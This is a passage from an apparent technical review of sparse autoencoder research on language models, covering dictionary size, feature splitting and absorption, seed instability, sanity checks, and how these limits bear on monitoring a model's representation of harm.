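Templeton and colleagues also checked whether whole families of concepts had latents. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts on which it fired, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, but one that mentioned such physicists and especially Feynman would just pass.

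Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest, with 34 million latents, had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in that dictionary.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often its name appeared in the training text. The researchers measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

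The number of alive latents is much smaller than the dictionary size, because many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The table shows the result of applying the rule to each dictionary. The thresholds are very rough, and the true ones should be slightly lower.

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Alive latents | Mentions per billion tokens for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
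| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

A concept named 200 times per billion tokens falls below the first two thresholds and above the third, so the rule predicts a latent for it only in the largest dictionary. A concept named 50 times per billion would need about 20 million alive latents for even odds of getting its own, or about 57 million in total if 65% were again dead. Because of dead latents, the largest dictionary's threshold is only about 12 times lower than the smallest's, even though it has 32 times as many latents.

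The count of 12 million alive latents may be too low. A name mentioned 83 times per billion tokens appears on average 0.83 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 44% of such samples don't contain it. A latent that fired only on that name could easily be counted as dead. This is less likely for the many latents that also fire on descriptions, but the count is still least certain for the rare concepts that a larger dictionary is supposed to add.

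The rule is hard to apply to moral concepts. The researchers chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and they counted mentions by searching for that word. Even then, searches for the metal lead also matched the verb. "Harm" and "unfair" are common enough that the rule would predict latents for both in all three dictionaries. But most texts about harm do not contain the word, and nobody has tested whether the frequency of the word or of the subject determines when a latent appears. Texts about a kind of harm with no settled name, such as a carer emptying a pensioner's account, would be difficult to count at all.

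The scoring would also be too generous for a broad moral concept, because the raters accepted a latent for part of the concept. This hardly matters for copper or Rotterdam, but a latent for racial discrimination in housing could count as covering injustice even if the dictionary had no latent for injustice in general. The prompt also names the concept, which makes the test easier than if the prompt only described it.

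The reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together specify New York City. In the same way, latents for theft, old age and trust might together specify the carer's fraud, though anyone monitoring for it would have to know which combination to look for. The researchers think the model probably has orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contain. They expect that finding them all with current methods would take far more computing power than training the model did.

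### Rarer features or finer slices of common ones

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as a problem of allocating a limited number of latents. Suppose each feature is either present with strength 1 or absent. Whenever a feature is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Giving a latent to a feature that is present with probability *p* therefore reduces the expected loss by *p*(1 − λ), so an SAE with *N* latents minimizes its loss by covering the *N* most common features. On this account, a larger dictionary adds features in order of frequency.

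Some features, such as the days of the week, have more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore use its extra latents to divide a common feature of this kind more finely and leave rarer features without any.

Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature is present with a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is $n^{-\beta}$. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents keep helping with the same feature for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE covers grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

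$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, 32 times as many latents would cover only 16 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common feature of this sort took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents covered only about 3 million features.

Nobody has measured α or β, so the researchers do not know which case applies to real language models. They also acknowledge that absorption violates their calculation's assumption that each latent serves only one feature. More reassuringly, the SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents early on when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. If a language model represents the severity of harm as the length of an arrow and the kind of harm as its direction, harm might not use up latents in this way.

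The eleven San Francisco latents could represent eleven things that the model distinguishes, or eleven slices of one region that the SAE separated because doing so improved its training objective. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same doubt about splitting in general, since narrower latents may reflect structure in the model or may improve the objective without recovering any more features.

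### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SAE stitching to test whether a latent from a larger SAE adds information to a smaller one. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents, so a researcher can add the larger SAE's latent to the smaller SAE's sum and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent is called a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented its information and the sum now includes it twice.

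They applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. They classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds after exploratory tests of which latents improved the reconstruction.

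Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. The pattern was similar on average for all 657. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something in these texts, not just describing it more coarsely.

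Leask and colleagues then converted small dictionaries into larger ones in steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288. At each step, they first added the novel latents, then replaced groups of similar latents in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts from the larger one. Adding novel latents increased the number active on each token, while replacing groups reduced it on average. Both changes improved reconstruction on average. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary thus cover new information, and others describe information the smaller one already covered, but more sparsely.

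This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but the division into novel and reconstruction latents is less useful for nested concepts. Suppose the small dictionary has a harm latent, and the large one has a torture latent whose decoder direction is the sum of a harm direction and a torture direction, as absorption would produce. If the two component directions have equal length and are at right angles, the similarity between the torture latent and the old harm latent is 1/√2, or about 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, the torture latent just counts as a reconstruction latent, even though the small dictionary had no way to represent torture. If the torture component were 10% longer, the similarity would fall to about 0.67 and the latent would count as novel. A torture latent that had not absorbed harm would have a similarity of 0 and would also count as novel. A count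 of novel latents could therefore miss new moral distinctions when their latents also include an old general concept.

### Breaking one latent into others

Some latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which is what composition would produce, as in the red triangle example. To see how common this was, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE breaks the first SAE's latents into a smaller set of parts, called meta-latents.

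A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents broke down the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary, using four meta-latents per latent on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

To test whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing them with the closest latents from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the results only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary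 therefore look like combinations of latents from a small one.

Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs can often be divided into simpler meaningful parts. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task, since no size gives a complete list of indivisible units. Their study covered only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

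The conclusion is stronger for the dictionary than for the language model. The meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The language model could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is partly aligned with the one for "scientist". Since a meta-SAE is also an SAE, sparsity could distort the parts it finds in the same ways.

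A meta-SAE could still be useful for studying moral concepts. If it found a large harm component in a torture latent, that would be a reason to check whether the general harm latent fires on torture. The component alone would not show that the harm latent fails to fire, because composition would produce much the same result. For example, a latent for cruelty to animals would break down into cruelty and animals whether or not the dictionary still had a working latent for cruelty.

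### Two dictionaries that differ only by chance

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed produces a different dictionary even when nothing else changes. Some of the differences attributed to dictionary size in all these comparisons may therefore come from the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the seed's effect by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

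In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the smaller model Pythia-160m, 42% were shared. Training more SAEs matched more latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the latents without partners were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Each training run missed some interpretable latents that another run found.

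Larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, whereas *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched in an SAE with only 15 latents. Comparisons between sizes are harder to interpret as dictionaries grow, because chance accounts for more of the difference. Templeton and colleagues describe only one dictionary of each size. Another run with 1 million latents might have included one for earthquakes, and another with 34 million might have divided San Francisco into seven or fifteen latents. Separating the effect of size from chance would take several runs at each size.

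Chance variation between training seeds is a weaker explanation for the stitching results. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, including the one by Leask and colleagues, found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. The SAEs in those studies were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. If less than 10% of latents change with the seed, this variation cannot explain most of the 43% (657 of 1,536) that had no close match in a dictionary half the size.

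The training method strongly affects how many latents reappear from one training run to another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In SAEs that keep the 64 most active latents on each token, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. In SAEs with an L1 penalty and nearly the same L0, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, but reconstruction was less accurate.

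The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also used an L1 penalty, so they may be more reproducible than the 30% figure suggests. But the largest has 2,048 times as many latents as these GPT-2 SAEs, and stability at one size is a poor predictor of stability at the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones and had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often covered phrases and broad groups of meanings. A latent for violence in general might therefore be fairly reproducible, but a latent for a rare kind of abuse is less likely to be, since latents that fire rarely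 tend to be unstable.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in another run, but together they point into much the same region of activation space every time. The researchers reproduced this in a toy model with 100 features, 20 of which shared two dimensions. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in each run. They divided the shared two-dimensional region differently each time, and a latent from it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The researchers do not claim that all instability in real models has this cause.

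If a language model represented kinds of harm in only a few dimensions, one training run of the autoencoder might divide them into physical and emotional harm, and another into deliberate and negligent harm. Each division could be accurate without being the one the model uses. An apparent split in a larger dictionary would show that the model represents more than one distinction among harms, but the names of the new latents would depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues likewise report that broad groups of related latents may be more consistent across seeds than individual latents, and they recommend publishing stability figures alongside reconstruction error.

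### A theory in which the general latent returns

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that there may be a correct set of indivisible features, and that much of the apparent disorder comes from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a large set, and that all combinations of *K* features occur. Under these assumptions, they prove that a dictionary smaller than the full set of features must sometimes use at least 2*K* latents at once to describe the activations exactly. A dictionary of any size must sometimes use at least *K*.

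Real SAEs have fewer latents than there are features, and they only approximate the activations. The researchers prove that such an SAE, with enough active latents, recovers the most common features first. The guarantee covers any feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. This condition is demanding. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*², the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

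The theory predicts that a larger dictionary should keep the common latents of a smaller one and add rarer ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. With a standard statistical method for finding the main directions in data, the overlap was at most 15%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents only become narrower as dictionaries grow.

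The researchers also explain how a general latent could disappear and come back as the dictionary grows. Suppose the model has features for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent for these features, the SAE learns something close to "pet". With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features separately, so splitting would be a problem of medium-sized dictionaries.

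In one example, a single latent in the 512-latent dictionary fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with *ab*, *ah*, *ap* and *as*. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent fired on all the *ah* words but only 24% of the *ab* words, 34% of the *ap* words and 39% of the *as* words. Separate latents fired on most of the remaining words. In the 131,072-latent dictionary, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of each group, and the specific latents were still there.

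But the SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active on each text, with a limit of 32 for the smaller ones and 128 for the largest. When the researchers raised the limit to 128 for the smaller SAEs too, the general latent no longer disappeared. They take this as a sign that too strict a limit may be the main cause of splitting.

They interpret the San Francisco latents in the same way. They think the latents for individual landmarks point in similar directions because each includes a direction for the region as well as its own, and that the sparsity penalty in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was too strong. If so, a large enough dictionary with a weaker penalty should have a general latent for the region and landmark latents that no longer resemble one another. Latents for two-letter beginnings such as *ab* and *ap* did become less alike in a larger dictionary. Their median similarity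 fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. Outside researchers cannot run the corresponding test on Claude 3 Sonnet because the model is proprietary.

This prediction seems to conflict with the proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption always lowers the loss for a nested pair because the two rest on different assumptions. The SAEs that Peng and colleagues studied have a fixed number of active latents, so activating fewer does not lower the loss. With an L1 penalty, switching off the general latent still reduces the penalty, however large the dictionary is. Unlike Chanin and colleagues, Peng and colleagues also allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one. A torture latent that included harm in a fixed proportion would then sometimes add too much harm to the reconstruction, and the general latent could not correct this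 because its activity cannot be negative. This error would remove part of absorption's advantage.

Harm may not meet the theory's other conditions. The proof for nested features assumes that only one specific feature of each family is present at a time, but several kinds of harm can occur together. The tests on known hierarchies used spelling, geography and biological species, where a case either belongs to a category or does not. Hierarchies extracted directly from the dictionary of 131,072 latents include one in which a general latent for food exists alongside more specific latents for potatoes and hash browns. Whether latents for harm, fraud and the theft of a pensioner's savings would also exist alongside each other depends on whether the language model has one general harm feature for the SAE to recover.

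## Absorption measured where the right answers are known

Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words to measure splitting and absorption in real language models, because whether a word starts with S is not open to dispute, whereas people can disagree about whether a text describes harm.

### The spelling test

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma models. The researchers tested the SAEs that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, which cover every layer of the model at several values of L0. Each prompt gives a few words with their first letters, then asks for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". Gemma 2 2B is good at this task. The researchers recorded the activation at that last word, before the model had to answer.

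For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the others, and choosing a latent with a 1-sparse probe gave nearly the same results.

No SAE matched the linear probe's average F1 score. The latents did best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best value varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. An L0 that produces a good latent for harm may therefore not be right for injustice.

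The probe has the advantage of being trained on the labels, so a latent's lower F1 score doesn't prove absorption. A latent could also miss words because its threshold is too high, or because it responds to something slightly different from the first letter. The researchers had to look at individual misses to find the cause.

### Why a latent for S missed "short"

In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT".

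The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the words it detects, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would. A researcher who read only the texts on which latent 1085 fires would label it "short" and have no reason to connect it with the letter S.

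The similarity doesn't show that the model uses this part of the latent. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does by ablation. They set one latent's activity to zero, ran the rest of the model and measured how the answer changed. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent's contribution was missing. To measure the change, they used the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.

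Ablating latent 1085 lowered this measure by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After the S direction was taken out of latent 1085's decoder direction, ablating what was left no longer had a large effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the latent's small S component, not on the much larger part that represents everything else about "short".

### Counting splits and absorption

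Splitting is easier to spot than absorption. In an SAE at layer 0, latent 7112 fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on words that start with a capital "L". A probe that uses both latents has an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe that uses one, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues count a split when adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after inspecting examples, and report that thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 work about as well.

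Their test for absorption has four steps:

1. Find all the latents into which the letter has split.
2. Collect the words on which none of these latents fires but the linear probe correctly recognizes the letter. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer, using a fast approximation to ablation.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

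The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe gets right. For example, suppose the probe recognizes 1,000 words that start with S, the S latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of the misses pass the last step. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the latents miss 15% of the words. The other 90 misses may have a different cause, or they may be absorption that the test is too strict to count.

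Chanin and colleagues think their rate is probably an underestimate. Their test misses cases in which two latents share the S direction, because neither has a much larger effect than the other. It also misses cases in which the S latent still fires weakly, as the parent latent did in their toy model when feature strengths varied. They describe a looser test that includes both kinds of case and measures each latent's share of the probe direction instead of using ablation. This test would catch more absorption, but it wouldn't give direct evidence that the model uses the information in the absorbing latent.

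The strict test also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26 layers. At around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it gives the answer. Beyond that layer, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, whatever information the latent carries. The researchers expect absorption to continue in later layers, but this test cannot detect it there.

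### Wider and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in the SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. It was also higher at low L0, which fits their proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Splitting was also more frequent at low L0. The absorption rate varied widely from letter to letter but showed no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, whether the SAEs used an L1 penalty or a fixed number of active latents.

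Absorption could also explain why changing a latent doesn't always change what the model does. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. These results are averages, and the model changed its answer completely for some words and not at all for others. If a latent for "short" supplies the S direction, switching off the S latent does nothing, because it was already off. Similarly, suppressing a model's harm latent might change how it handles some kinds of harm but not others.

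*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, extended the absorption test to all layers, to weakly firing latents and to several absorbing latents at once. The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with size in all seven designs, though only slightly in one that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Absorption decreased as L0 rose.

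Over the same range of sizes, reconstruction and automated scores for how interpretable the latents were generally improved. A researcher who chose a dictionary by those two measures would therefore tend to get more absorption. All sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger dictionaries may have been less fully trained. Undertraining seems unlikely to explain the whole trend, because many scores for the 16,000-latent SAEs made most of their gains in the first tenth of training.

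The results looked quite different in Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think it represents spelling and other tested concepts too weakly for the tests to work well. A test for the absorption of injustice would also need a model that represents injustice reliably, because otherwise the SAE might miss the concept due to the model's weak representation.

### Latents that fail on similar texts

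In the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, a language model writes new passages resembling those on which a latent fires. The test doesn't need labels, so it works for any concept. They applied it to 29 Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often latents fire. At a given size, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends match those for absorption.

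However, a low score doesn't explain why a latent failed, and a latent affected by absorption can still score high. The language model is instructed not to introduce kinds of variation missing from the examples. Suppose a harm latent fires on every kind of harm except financial exploitation, which another latent has absorbed. None of its example passages will be about financial exploitation, so the new passages shouldn't be either, and the latent could score close to 1. The test is therefore better at finding latents that miss cases erratically than latents that miss a whole category.

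The test itself can also cause a latent to fail. Eight readable latents in the million-latent SAE had a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have scored zero because the new passages opened with the words that should have activated them, leaving no earlier context to respond to.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reaches a different conclusion about the number of active latents. The paper trains SAEs on GPT-2 that keep the *k* highest-scoring latents on each input, then checks whether the same latents stay active when texts are rephrased without changing their meaning. Its first comparison increased *k* and dictionary size together, so a second experiment covered all nine combinations of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare latents for each combination.

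| Setting | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents kept (32, 64 or 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144 or 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Keeping more latents clearly reduced sensitivity, while dictionary size made little difference. The paper attributes the loss to competition between latents at the cutoff. In one example, a latent ranked 128th on the original text, just high enough for the SAE to keep it. It fell to 155th on the rephrased text and switched off, although the meaning had not changed. In the group of active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% switched off after rephrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest above it.

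Tian and colleagues instead found higher sensitivity at higher L0, but they examined different cases. They took ten of their 15 example passages from those on which the latent fired most strongly, and chose the other five in a way that also favoured strong activity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* counts every case in which a latent is active, including those just above the cutoff. Keeping more latents adds weak activity, which a small change of wording can remove. A higher L0 could therefore make a harm latent more reliable on clear cases of harm while adding borderline cases on which it is unreliable. Both changes would affect a monitor that counted any activity as an alarm.

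The GPT-2 results are a limited guide to monitoring. In the rephrasing test, the SAE's input was the average activation of all the tokens in a text, although the SAE had trained on single tokens. The "rare" latents are active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, a range that includes quite ordinary latents. In the largest dictionary with *k* at 128, the average latent can be active on at most about 1% of inputs. Latents below 0.5%, which might include those for unusual kinds of harm, don't count towards the averages. Dictionary size may also matter more in other models. In Gemma-2-9B, with *k* fixed at 64, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents.

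### Trained dictionaries and partly random ones

All these tests treat a latent as a possible match for something the model represents. But among tens of thousands of latents, a researcher might find one that fits a concept reasonably well by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SAEs do when their latents are not freely learned.

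The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently, so nesting cannot explain why the SAEs missed the others.

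The researchers then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One version kept its random initial decoder directions throughout training. Another could change them, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third kept its random encoder directions, so training could change only its thresholds and decoder. The table gives results for one SAE design with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

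| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores for the latents were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found the model's features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

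The restricted SAEs don't match the trained one as closely as their best scores suggest, because those scores come from different versions. The version that scores best on probing does badly on editing, and the one that scores best on editing does worse on probing. Across both language models and several layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

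The version that stays near its random start can also learn a lot. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, yet it was enough to determine the model's answer. The researchers calculate that a decoder direction in this version has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature, but it could still have a large enough component along that feature to be useful.

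The probing test may also be too coarse to separate good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds and found that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The scores of 0.72 and 0.69 in the table differ by only 0.03. A version of the test with 113 sets of labelled texts instead of five can detect a difference of 0.004. A single set of texts about harm would probably not be enough to rank SAEs by how well they represent harm.

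Neither study examined the absorption test. The test has some protection against chance matches because it checks what the model does when a latent is missing. But a poor dictionary could also have a low absorption rate. If a random dictionary spread the S direction over dozens of latents, no single latent would dominate, and the strict test would count no absorption. A low rate is therefore a good sign only if the general latent also has high recall.

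### From letters to harm

The conditions that produce absorption also occur outside spelling, and there is some evidence of absorption among words with related meanings. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption for families of concepts in GPT-2 and found less of it in an SAE whose entries can have several dimensions than in a standard SAE of matched size.

Dalili and Mahdavi's work on months suggests a further source of splitting. They identified 77 latents in an SAE for Mistral-7B that respond to the names of months, and the 12 that contribute most to representing months supply only 28% of the group's activity. The months form a two-dimensional ring. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a feature varies in two dimensions and only one latent can be active for it at a time, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the minimum number of latents. If both dimensions can have active latents at once,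 a small fixed number is enough. If harm also has two dimensions, dozens of harm latents might not correspond to dozens of separate concepts. The first-letter test would then need changes, because it compares latents with a single probe direction.

Absorption rates varied widely even among letters, so the average over all 26 is a poor guide to the rate for one moral concept. A letter's latent loses cases mostly to latents for single words, each covering a tiny share of the words that start with that letter. A latent for harm, by contrast, could lose cases to one for domestic violence, which might cover a large share of the harmful texts in a test.

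Suppose a harm latent has perfect precision and 80% recall, for an F1 score of about 0.89. If a latent for domestic violence catches another 10% of the cases, the two together score about 0.95, and the result counts as a split. If it catches only another 3%, they score about 0.91. That increase is below the threshold for a split, and the same behaviour could count as absorption. The dividing line is at about 5%, so the label could depend on how many texts about domestic violence the researcher chose to include.

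Finding the misses would be harder too. The first-letter test treats a word as missed if the probe recognizes the letter and the latents don't fire, and the spelling confirms that the probe is right. Labels for harm can't confirm this as reliably. If a harmless report about a victim support charity were mislabelled as harmful and the probe relied on the word "victim", a harm latent that correctly didn't fire would appear to have missed it.

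The ablation step needs a question whose answer depends on the concept and fits in one token. A researcher could ask whether a text describes harm and measure how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no". But while the first letter of "short" is available at a single word, the harm in the report about the carer becomes clear only over several words: she moves the savings, they belong to the pensioner, and the account is her own. Removing a latent at one of these words might barely change the model's answer because the other words still carry the information. The strict test would then find no dominant latent, even if a latent for financial exploitation had taken over the harm direction at every one of these words.

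## What the unexplained reconstruction error contains

A dictionary might lack a latent for financial exploitation for three reasons. Several latents could represent the concept together, such as, in the carer's case, those for theft, old age and trust. The SAE could have left the concept out of its reconstruction, so that only the reconstruction error contains it. Or the model itself might not distinguish financial exploitation from other dealings with money, in which case no dictionary could have a latent for it.

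The remedy depends on why no single latent represents the distinction. If several latents represent it together, a monitor can track the combination. If the distinction is only in the reconstruction error, a monitor that uses this SAE's latents will miss it, but a probe on the activation could still detect it. If the model doesn't represent the distinction at all, changing the SAE won't help.

### Probing the activation, the reconstruction and the error

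Three linear probes can help tell these cases apart. A researcher labels texts as describing financial exploitation or not, and records the activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error $x - \hat{x}$ for each text. They then train one probe on each of these three vectors and test it on new texts.

| Probe on activation | Probe on reconstruction | Probe on error | Likely explanation |
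|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds or fails | One or more latents carry the distinction |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Only the error carries it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The reconstruction and the error each hold part of it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model does not represent it at this layer, or not along a single direction |

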